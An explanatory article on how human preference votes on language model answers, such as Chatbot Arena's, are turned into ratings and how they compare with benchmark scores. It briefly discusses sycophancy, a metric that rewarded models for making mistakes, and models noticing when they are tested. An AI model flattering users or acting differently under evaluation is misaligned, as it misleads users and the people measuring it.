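# Human preference judgements of language model answers, and how they compare with benchmark scores

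## What is a preference judgement, and how does it differ from a benchmark score?

A language model is a program that has learned, from large amounts of text, to write answers to whatever a user types in (the prompt). Two common ways to measure how good a model is are preference judgements and benchmarks. A *preference judgement* is a person's choice of the best of two or more answers to the same prompt. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a set scoring rule, such as an answer key. The two methods often agree about which models are strong, but not always. Some disagreements involve *ensembles*, systems that answer by using several models, or several samples from one model. Developers have reported that people preferred ensembles of cheap models to models in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, even though the GPT-4-class models scored higher on benchmarks.

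### One prompt, scored twice

Suppose two models get the prompt "Write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers." The median is the middle value of the sorted list or, if the list has an even number of entries, the average of the middle two. Model A replies with only four lines of correct code. Model B replies with a paragraph on what a median is, neatly commented code, and a worked example on the list 3, 1, 2. But when the number of entries is even, B's code wrongly returns the upper of the two middle values, so the list 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 3 instead of 2.5.

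An *arena* is a public site where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote. The user who typed the prompt sees both answers side by side. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where she can vote for either answer, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting before deciding. If she never tries an even-length list, B may well look better to her because it includes an explanation and its example gives the right result. If she votes for B, the site records the win but not her reason.

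On a coding benchmark, a script grades the replies without anyone reading them. It extracts each function and runs it on inputs for which the benchmark's makers have already written down the correct outputs. A's function passes, but B's fails at the first even-length list, and B gets no credit for its explanation. If both functions had been correct, the two models would have received the same score, however different their replies were to read. Multiple-choice items are simpler to grade, since the script only has to compare the letter the model picked with the answer key. MMLU, a collection of exam questions from dozens of subjects, uses multiple choice, while HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, is graded by running the model's code. In both, the model's score is the share of items it gets right.

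Votes are usually summarised as a *win rate*, the share of comparisons that a system wins, which depends on how ties are counted. A model with 55 wins, 15 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 62.5% if a tie counts as half a win, about 65% if ties are excluded, and 55% if only outright wins count. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a dataset of 128,287 human comparisons, uses the first convention, with 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a tie and 1 for a win. This scale has no separate value for "both are bad", so a pair of excellent answers and a pair of useless ones can both be recorded as 0.5.

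A win rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the opponent. In the early Chatbot Arena data, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its battles against an older GPT-4 and 90% against Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model. A model's benchmark score, by contrast, doesn't change when a stronger model takes the same test. To combine many pairings into a single ranking, arenas fit a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each system one strength score and predicts the winner of a pairing from the difference between the two scores.

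### Other ways of asking people

Chiang and colleagues give a practical reason for asking people to choose between two answers instead of marking each out of ten. It is hard to hold a large crowd of volunteers to the same grading standard, but anyone can say which answer they like more. However, a bare choice doesn't record how much better the winner was, or whether either answer was any good. Some designs recover part of this information. NVIDIA, comparing models that answer questions about driving footage, lets annotators choose among five options from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", and also lets them mark both outputs as bad or skip the match.

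In the older approach, a rater sees one answer and scores it on a scale, such as 1 to 7. The score records a level of quality, and this works when there is only one answer to look at. But one person may give a 4 to an answer that another would give a 6, and the same person may get stricter over an afternoon. This variation can easily hide small differences between two good models.

In a live A/B test, a company randomly assigns some of its users to one model and some to another, then compares what the two groups do, such as whether they come back the next day, how long they talk and how often they ask for an answer again. Nobody has to judge the answers, and the test measures actual behaviour, which makes it useful for finding out whether a product will keep its users. But it doesn't show why users behave as they do. A long conversation can mean that the user was enjoying it or that they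 had to keep asking because the early answers were wrong.

Behavioural measures also need careful design. In June 2026 Arena, the company that Chatbot Arena has become, began ranking agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) using signals such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval. One signal, "steerability", originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user had corrected it. A model therefore had to make mistakes to earn any credit, and making more gave it more chances. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company rewrote the measure that September so that it also counts getting things right the first time.

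A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for grading an answer. For the median function, it might give five points for correct output on every list, two for coping with an empty list, and three for an explanation that a beginner could follow. If neither function copes with an empty list, A gets five points and B gets three. If the explanation were worth six points, B would win. A rubric shows the reasons for a verdict, which a vote does not, but someone still has to choose the criteria and their weights, and anything the list omits goes ungraded. A *model judge* is a language model that grades or compares answers in place of a person, with or without a rubric. It is fast and cheap, but how closely it agrees with people has to be measured. Arena, a site built around human votes, has used one since October 2026 to decide whether a failed command in an agent's session was the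 agent's fault.

### Why researchers turned to votes

Most requests people make of a chatbot, such as for a letter of condolence or a holiday plan, have no single correct answer. One of the main criticisms Chiang and colleagues make of conventional benchmarks is that their questions are not open-ended, and that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard to establish or doesn't exist.

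Their other main complaint is contamination. Models learn from text on the internet, where benchmark questions are posted, so a model may eventually train on the questions and their answers. Its score then reflects memory as well as skill, and you can't tell from the score alone how much of each. Arena users, by contrast, write new prompts every day.

These are separate problems, though, and only the first strictly requires votes. Chiang and colleagues classify evaluations by whether the questions are fixed or fresh and whether scoring uses an answer key or a preference, and all four combinations exist. Weekly programming contests supply fresh questions that have right answers. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use fixed questions and a model judge that approximates human preference. Someone worried only about leaked questions could write new ones and still use an answer key. Benchmarks with fixed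 questions and an answer key remain the most common, partly because they are cheap and anyone can repeat them.

A newer worry is that models may be able to tell when they are being tested. Arena argued in its October 2026 funding announcement, quoted in Chinese in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), that a fixed benchmark fails once a model notices it is being tested. Arena sells an alternative to fixed benchmarks, so it has an interest in making this argument. A model might also be able to recognise an arena.

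### Chatbot Arena

Arena, the best-known source of preference judgements, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders had built an open model called Vicuna and used GPT-4 to grade it, but they wrote in their launch post that this method did not give them scalable ratings they could update step by step. So they put several open models online and asked the public to judge their answers. The site opened on 24 April 2023, and about a week later Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first leaderboard in *Chatbot Arena*, with Vicuna at the top. The project was later renamed LMArena, became a company in April 2025, and took the name Arena in January 2026.

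The basic procedure has hardly changed. A user types a prompt and two anonymous models answer. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains that the user can continue with the same pair until she votes, after which the site shows the names and draws new models for the next prompt. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. Users can also choose two models by name and compare them, but those votes are not counted. The early team also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or a company, since an answer containing "I am Claude" would reveal which model wrote it. Conversations in that early data averaged 1.3 turns, so most of the votes must have rested on a single exchange.

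Since May 2026, the ranking has also included votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which Arena turns into battles partway through. This brings in longer and harder prompts. Arena found that users in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. It now estimates both effects and corrects for them when it computes the ratings.

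Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it is listed on the leaderboard. Developers may also enter unreleased models under code names and see the results privately. Every battle includes at least one model that is already public.

Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models in January 2024. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes and 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first and the original GPT-4 of March 2023 ranked 307th, so an old result that says a model "beats GPT-4" may refer to a comparison with a model that now ranks far down the list. In June 2026, Arena reported a company total of more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly users. It did not break the votes down, so that total is not comparable with the leaderboard's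 count.

Arena is also a business. It raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). It earns its money by selling evaluations, including to the laboratories whose models it ranks. This is relevant when reading the rankings, though it doesn't show that they are skewed.

The French government has run a non-commercial arena called compar:IA since October 2024. It uses the same blind comparison and also lets users react to single messages within a conversation. By February 2026 it had more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data was in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) write in *compar:IA* that they designed the ranking to reflect what users prefer, not how well a model performs a given task. They call the positions indicative because the mix of prompts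 and the kind of people who take part both affect the result.

### What people like, what is correct, and what helps them

A preference for B doesn't show that B is the better answer. In the median function example, the user preferred B even though A was correct and B had a bug. Neither her vote nor the test suite shows which answer helped her more, because that depends on what she needed it for. If she was revising for a statistics exam and wanted to know what a median is, B's paragraph may have helped her more than four lines of code with no explanation, despite the bug. If she pasted B's function into a script that reports salaries, it did her harm, and she may not find out for months.

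The answer people prefer is often also correct and helpful, because people tend to dislike answers they can see are wrong, and wrong answers seldom help. Preference, correctness and helpfulness differ mostly when the user can't easily check the answer or doesn't want to. The standard example is *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy. Someone who asks whether their business plan is sound may well prefer a positive answer even if the plan is flawed.

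A vote is direct evidence of what people like at the moment of reading, while a benchmark with a sound answer key is direct evidence of correctness on the kind of question it contains. Both are only indirect evidence of whether an answer helped the user. So are return visits, since people go back to many things that do them no good. Measuring help directly would require following up after the conversation, for example to see whether a student passed her exam or whether a user's salary figures were right.

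## How do votes become a ranking, and how certain is it?

The 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 make 90,951 possible pairings. If the leaderboard's 9.2 million votes were spread evenly, each pairing would have about 100, enough to estimate its win rate only to within about 10 percentage points. Many pairings have probably never happened, since some models left the site before others arrived. An arena therefore has to infer a ranking from incomplete head-to-head results, which requires an assumption about what the result of one pairing implies for another.

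### One score per model

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assumes that one number per competitor is enough. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as a pulls away from b. Put the other way round, a − b is the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning. Because only differences matter, adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, and an arena has to fix the scale by hand. Chatbot Arena did it by setting one open model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, at 1,114 points, according to Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*.

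A program finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. This is an ordinary logistic regression. Each vote is a row of data with +1 in one model's column, −1 in its opponent's and 0 everywhere else, and the fitted coefficients are the scores. Chatbot Arena's makers used an off-the-shelf logistic regression routine, as the blogger cthorrez points out. At the best fit, the number of wins the formula predicts for each model equals its actual number.

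The coefficients are small numbers such as 0.4, so arenas convert them to an Elo-style rating scale, which comes from chess. They multiply each coefficient by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and add a constant. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 70 of 100. A's odds against B are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. B's odds against C are 70 to 30, or 2.33, which gives B a lead of about 147 points. Although nobody has compared A with C yet, adding the two leads puts A about 218 points ahead of C. This is equivalent to multiplying the odds, which gives 3.5, so the formula predicts that A will beat C 78% of the time.

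Now suppose 100 people do compare A with C, and only 55 choose A. Chance alone would produce so large a mismatch well under 1% of the time. No set of three scores can reproduce all three results, so the regression settles on a compromise:

| Pairing | Votes for the first | Predicted after refitting | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 51.7% | 12 |
| B against C | 70% | 61.7% | 83 |
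| A against C | 55% | 63.3% | 95 |

Every prediction is now off by about 8 percentage points. A's lead over B has dropped from 70 points to 12, although none of the votes between A and B has changed.

The compromise also depends on how many votes each pairing contributes. If A and C had met only a handful of times, the gap between them would stay near 218 points, but if they had met a million times, it would fall to about 35. The way an arena chooses opponents could therefore change the ratings. To prevent this, Chiang and colleagues weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair, so that the scores estimate the result of a tournament in which every pairing is equally common.

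### Why arenas gave up chess-style updating

The Elo system from chess works differently from arena ratings, although people often call those ratings "Elo scores". Elo updates the two players' ratings after each game instead of using all the games together. It adjusts each rating by K × (result − expected result), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a chosen constant. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) gives Chatbot Arena's early K as 4. With that setting, a model gained 2 points for beating an equal and about 3.6 for beating an opponent rated 400 points higher.

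Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose two models start with equal ratings and each beats the other once. The first winner is rated higher going into the second game, so its defeat is a slight upset and it loses slightly more points than it gained. The second winner therefore finishes ahead, by a tiny margin if K is 4 and by about 3 points if K is 32. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once and rates the two models exactly equal.

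In December 2023, when it had more than 130,000 votes, Chatbot Arena switched from a running Elo score to a Bradley-Terry score fitted to all the votes. Chiang, Li and colleagues (2023) explained in *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* that the new ratings were much more stable and had more precise confidence intervals. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a running score adapts when the data change but never settles on a true value, while a fitted score settles but doesn't adapt. Adapting is important for rating chess players, who may improve with age. A language model with fixed weights doesn't change, so a fitted score suits it better. But if a company alters a model without announcing it and keeps the same name, votes on the old version still count towards the score.

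*AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan, 2025) describes a comparison of rating systems that found a different weakness in Bradley-Terry. It was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a system common in e-sports, gave the most consistent results, while Elo depended heavily on its settings. The weakness in Bradley-Terry applies to Arena because its models have very uneven numbers of comparisons. LMArena, as the company was then called, has since released its ranking code, which includes a reweighting step meant to treat models with few battles fairly.

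### What to do with ties

The formula cannot represent a tie. Huang and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena therefore counts each decisive vote as two matches with the same outcome, and each tie as one win and one loss, so a tie is worth half a win to each side. The alternative is to discard ties.

The treatment of ties changes the size of the gaps between models. If the model in the earlier example, with 55 wins, 15 ties and 30 losses, had faced a single opponent, it would lead by 89 points with ties counted as half a win and by 105 with ties left out. The differences add up across a whole leaderboard. On 18 November 2026, Arena's standard table put the top model 238 points above the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The gap was 348 points in Arena's version without ties, which had about a quarter fewer votes for the leading models. A 238-point lead means that the newer model should get 80%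 of the votes, with ties split evenly, while a 348-point lead means that it should win 88% of the votes in which people chose a side. Both figures are reasonable, but they measure different things, so ratings from the two tables can't be mixed.

Neither rule predicts how often two models will tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) criticises Chatbot Arena's method for this and for ignoring correlations between models' results. The Rao-Kupper model of 1967 handles ties by making them a third possible outcome, which becomes more likely as the two scores get closer.

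### Reading a rating gap

A gap converts directly into a win probability:

| Gap in points | Expected share of votes for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 25 | 53.6% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text leaderboard with 1507 points and Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1505, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the Arena tables from a Chinese technology news site. With a two-point lead, about 503 of every 1,000 people comparing the two models would be expected to prefer Fable 5. The data could not support even that small a lead, because the interval was ±5 points for Fable 5, which had 27,189 votes, and ±4 for Opus 4.6, which had 72,099. If the two errors are independent, the gap could be anywhere from about 4 points in Opus 4.6's favour to 8 in Fable 5's.

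By 23 November, new models had taken the top places. The ratings, intervals and vote counts below are from IT之家, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

| Place | Model | Rating | Votes | Leader's expected share against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ±10 | 4,262 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ±5 | 27,193 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ±9 | 5,555 | 52.0% |
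| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ±6 | 16,158 | 52.3% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ±6 | 18,286 | 53.0% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ±4 | 64,074 | 53.7% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | 1488 ±4 | 44,364 | 55.6% |

Carbon's lead over Argon is well within the margin of error, but its lead over Opus 4.7, in tenth place, is outside it, so Carbon is very probably more popular than Opus 4.7. Even so, Opus 4.7 would get about 46 in 100 votes between the two, and a user who switched from one to the other might not notice any difference for days.

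The intervals shrink with the square root of the number of votes. For a model matched against others of about its own strength, the 95% interval is roughly ±680 divided by the square root of its vote count. This gives ±10 for Carbon, which matches the table, and slightly less than the published figure for the models with more votes. By the same rule, establishing a 2-point lead would take more than 200,000 votes for each of the two models. The largest count among the top 300 models on the 18 November table was 194,909.

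Because the intervals of so many neighbouring models overlap, Arena publishes a "rank spread" next to each model's place. The best place a model could have is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval has an upper end above its own lower end. On 18 November, Carbon's spread was 1 to 3. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new model with 3,995 votes and an interval of ±10, was in 24th place. Its spread was 9 to 50, so 24th was one of more than forty plausible places.

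### What the intervals leave out

This kind of confidence interval describes how much the rating would vary if the arena collected a new batch of similar votes. Chiang and colleagues compute it with the "sandwich" estimate, which remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry assumption is false. But in that case the interval surrounds the best compromise score, like the 12-point gap in the example above, and more votes will only narrow the interval around that compromise.

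The calculation also treats every vote as separate evidence. In the early data, 90,051 users cast 243,329 votes, an average of 2.7 each, and some must have voted far more. Someone who loves long answers will repeatedly favour the same wordy models, and their twentieth such vote adds less information than the first. If each voter cast 20 votes involving a given model, and the outcomes for each voter had a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide as the calculated one. Chiang and colleagues compare each visitor's votes with past votes on the same pairs to catch abnormal behaviour, but a devoted user with ordinary tastes would pass that test. The intervals also leave out error from differences between voters and from how companies choose which models to enter.

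Ratings also depend on the mix of prompts, because each rating is an average over whatever people happened to ask. If students come back in September and the share of homework questions doubles, a model that is good at homework will rise without having changed. This is one reason arenas also publish ratings for particular kinds of prompt. Style control, which adjusts the ratings for length and formatting, does not correct for this shift.

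The scores of established models have been fairly steady. Between 7 September and 23 November 2026, Claude Fable 5 went from 1507 to 1504, Claude Opus 4.6 from 1505 to 1503, Kimi K3 from 1489 to 1488 and Qwen 3.8 Max from 1480 to 1484, while GLM 5.3 stayed at 1482. This is only partly reassuring, because the November ratings still included most of the September votes.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

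The single-score assumption fails completely when preferences run in a circle, which can happen even when every voter is consistent. For example, an arena's prompts might be split equally between code, stories and translations, with people ranking three models A, B, C on code, B, C, A on stories, and C, A, B on translations. Overall, A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A, each with two thirds of the votes.

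A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three models the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing, when the true figure is 67%. With a million votes, those ratings would have tiny intervals despite the wrong predictions. Some extensions can represent circles. One of them, mElo, gives each model extra numbers besides its overall strength. With such extensions, the models no longer form a simple list from best to worst, which is what most leaderboard readers want. Small circles among the top models would also be hard to detect, since nearly all of those pairings are close to 50%.

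Circles also make ratings vulnerable to duplicates. If we add a copy of C to the example and let every pair meet equally often, B's good results against C count twice, and so do A's poor ones. The new fit puts B about 58 points above A, even though neither model has changed and A still wins two thirds of their direct comparisons. Weighting all pairings equally doesn't help, because the copy adds new pairings.

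A real trio is unlikely to be as lopsided as this one, and copies would not distort the ranking if a single score described every pairing. But near-copies are common. Anthropic had six of the top ten places on the 23 November table, and Arena lists some models twice, with different settings for the amount of reasoning before the answer.

Duplicate prompts can do similar damage. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge every pair of 17 models on each of 500 challenging prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the 17, came first. The researchers then added extra copies of prompts on which it did badly. After they had added 250 copies, it had fallen well down the Elo ranking, even though the test contained no new questions.

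They propose a different rating method, based on game theory. One player chooses a prompt that will separate the models, a second chooses a model, and a third chooses a challenger to beat it. Ratings depend on how models perform when all three play well. A second copy of a prompt gives the first player no new option, so adding copies doesn't change the ratings. In the experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first under this method even with 500 added copies.

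The result is limited evidence about arenas for two reasons. The judge was a model, and the same model came first, as Liu and colleagues warn. The researchers also chose the copies to do as much harm as possible, which ordinary users don't do. Still, the arithmetic behind the fall is the same whoever judges, because an average moves towards whatever is asked most.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the ranking is for. If 1,000 people ask for a cover letter, their prompts are nearly redundant as a test of skill but accurately record demand. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory. Their stronger argument is that counting them gives developers an incentive to specialise. In a simulation, they added a series of new models, each built to get the highest possible Elo rating. The models became more and more specialised in whichever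 skill was most common among the starting prompts, and neglected the others. A ranking weighted by demand may suit someone choosing a general assistant, but a laboratory that uses it to guide development could end up with a narrower model.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues also tested the rankings by looking for the fewest votes they could delete to change which model ranks first. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, deleted the votes that contributed most, and refitted the ranking to check the result. The refitting confirms each change they report, but the method may miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the top model.

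In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting just two moved GPT-4-0125-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, out of first place and put the slightly older GPT-4-1106-preview there instead. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five. The two votes that decided first place were both upsets, in which the 1106 version had lost to Vicuna 13B, then ranked 43rd, and to StripedHyena Nous 7B, ranked 45th. Upsets matter more because a vote influences the fit in proportion to how surprising it is. If a model had a 95% chance of winning, a loss influences the fit 19 times as strongly as a win.

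The researchers ran the same check on other arenas, on MT-Bench, and on two sports:

| Data | Who decided | Deletions that change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | Model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
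| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was the most robust because it used 80 carefully written questions and expert raters. That may be right, but MT-Bench also included only six models, and a short list has fewer near-ties. The basketball figure also suggests that careful data collection doesn't guarantee a robust ranking, since NBA results are carefully recorded and the top of that ranking was almost as fragile as Chatbot Arena's.

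The two-vote result is less alarming than it sounds, because those were the worst two votes to lose out of 57,477. Deleting two at random would rarely change the leader. The test mainly detects a tie at the top, which the confidence intervals should already show. They don't always show it, however. Huang and colleagues also looked at rankings based on intervals, and found arenas where one model was alone in first place until they deleted a small fraction of the votes.

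After further voting, the two GPT-4 versions had the same score on Arena's standard table. By 18 November 2026, the newer version had 93,439 votes and the older one 100,105, and both scored 1313 ±4.

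## How closely do human preferences and benchmark scores agree?

Human preferences and benchmark scores agree closely about which models are better when the comparison covers a wide range of models, old and new. They agree much less among models of similar strength, and some benchmarks are almost unrelated to what people prefer. Most studies rank the same group of models by people's votes or ratings and by benchmark scores, then compare the two rankings.

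### Rank correlation

The usual measure is Spearman's *rank correlation*, written ρ. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical, 0 when they have nothing to do with each other, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. With n models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

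Suppose five models take a benchmark and also face voters:

| Model | Benchmark rank | Vote rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squares add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The two rankings put eight of the ten possible pairs in the same order, but the benchmark's top model is the voters' third choice. Five models are also too few to rule out chance, because if the voters' order were random, ρ would be 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

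Some studies instead report the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the models' two sets of scores fit a straight line. Unlike Spearman's correlation, which uses only the models' order, it takes into account the size of the gaps between scores.

Both measures of agreement are higher when a study pools models of very different strength. Suppose five new models all beat five old ones, on the benchmark and in the votes, but the two rankings are unrelated within each group of five. Over all ten models, ρ is 0.76, even though the benchmark and the votes agree only on the obvious point that the new models are better than the old ones.

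The same thing happens when researchers compare benchmarks with one another. *Benchmark correlations*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test. A benchmark with results from 2019 to 2025 therefore tends to correlate highly with others, while one with results only for recent models can correlate less. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks in that analysis was 0.73, which is a useful comparison for the figures below.

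### Arena ratings against composite scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a single ability score for each model from its results on many benchmarks of coding, mathematics, knowledge and other skills. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of which models academic papers test, compared the index with Arena ratings for 53 models, using data from April 2026. It reports a rank correlation of 0.92 and a Pearson correlation of 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 0.96. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style ratings out of the index, so the agreement is not circular.

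If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.92 means the two measures put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order. The benchmarks that make up the Epoch index have a median correlation of 0.90 with it, even though they have the advantage that the index is calculated from them. On this evidence, Arena votes track general capability about as well as a typical benchmark does.

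But the correlation is this high partly because the models in such comparisons differ greatly in strength. If their index scores covered half the range, with the same scatter around the line, the Pearson correlation would fall from 0.93 to about 0.79. With a third of the range, it would be about 0.66. Near the top of the leaderboard, where the margins of error overlap, noise lowers the correlation further because part of the ranking there is due to chance, which no benchmark could match.

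Other comparisons have found weaker agreement. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured the capability of 20 models with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite, and compared it with six alternative measures. The index had a rank correlation of 0.97 with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but only 0.75 with Arena's text ratings, the lowest of the six. It correlated at least as strongly with the models' release dates as with Arena's ratings. Ratings from compar:IA, the French government's arena, have a correlation of about 0.72 with the Epoch index over 38 models.

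### Ten models from the same base

Comparing models of the same size and age removes the effect of both. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model, an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They tested the assistants on 20 benchmarks and let visitors to a conference and a website vote on pairs of anonymous answers. They based each assistant's overall benchmark score on 12 of the tests, measuring how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own finished assistant it had closed.

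That score had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ratings from 795 votes, and controlling for style hardly changed it. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so there was probably some real agreement that had nothing to do with bigger or newer models being better. Single benchmarks varied enormously:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with votes |
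|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat answers, graded by a model judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Chat answers, graded by a model judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

The two benchmarks at the top of the table use a model judge to grade open-ended answers, so they are close to being preference judgements. The model with the best AIME score came eighth out of ten in the votes. But the table doesn't show that people dislike models that are good at mathematics, because the two mathematics results are within the range of chance and each contest has only about 30 problems.

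Huang, Wang and colleagues then gave each agent the votes on its own model and three more days of training. Eight of the ten models improved with voters relative to NVIDIA's assistant, and the median change across all ten was a gain of 28 points. Benchmark scores barely changed, and the changes in the two measures correlated at −0.19. Ten models are too few to establish that the true correlation is zero, and a moderate positive correlation would also fit the data. Still, this comparison matters most to developers, who want to know whether their latest change improved a model. Even when two sets of scores correlate strongly across models, a gain in one may not come with a gain in the other.

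### InstructGPT

The best-known early disagreement between human preferences and benchmark scores dates from 2022. GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, was trained to continue text and often failed to do what users asked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tuned GPT-3 first on answers written by hired labellers, then on the labellers' rankings of the model's own answers. They called the result InstructGPT and made it in three sizes.

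Labellers compared each model's answers to customers' prompts with those of the same baseline model. The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did better than the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When labellers compared the two 175-billion-parameter models directly, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. People who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not simply learned the tastes of those who had.

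The test scores look quite different. In the table, "first recipe" means the tuning method as OpenAI originally ran it, and all the models had a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3, 175B | First recipe, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
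| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |

With the first recipe, the 175-billion-parameter model's scores fell on all four tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with training a model to behave better. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in, and labellers liked the corrected version about as much as the first. Some scores rose. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the final model got 77%, compared with 61% for GPT-3.

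The clearest disagreement involves the small model, which people preferred to the large GPT-3 even though it scored 11 to 23 points lower on every test in the table. Most of that gap came from its size, since an untuned GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters had fairly similar scores. The tuning had a large effect on labellers' opinion of the model but only a small one on its test results.

### Four Llamas and 160 benchmarks

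The InstructGPT comparison covered one family of models and a handful of tests. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) looked for a general pattern. They paid 2,104 people to compare answers from the four chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, with GPT-3.5's answers in 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people judged each comparison on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers sorted the results into 55 categories and subcategories, such as factual questions and coding, and correlated the results in each with the models' scores on 160 benchmarks, counting the subjects within MMLU and similar collections separately.

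Most of the correlations between benchmark scores and the annotators' judgements were strongly positive. The benchmarks with the strongest correlations included several MMLU subjects (nutrition and sociology among them), parts of the BIG-Bench Hard reasoning collection, HellaSwag, the ARC science questions and the RACE reading test. Others had little or no correlation, including OpenBookQA, COPA and SIQA, which test elementary science and common sense, and ETHOS, which tests whether a model recognises hate speech.

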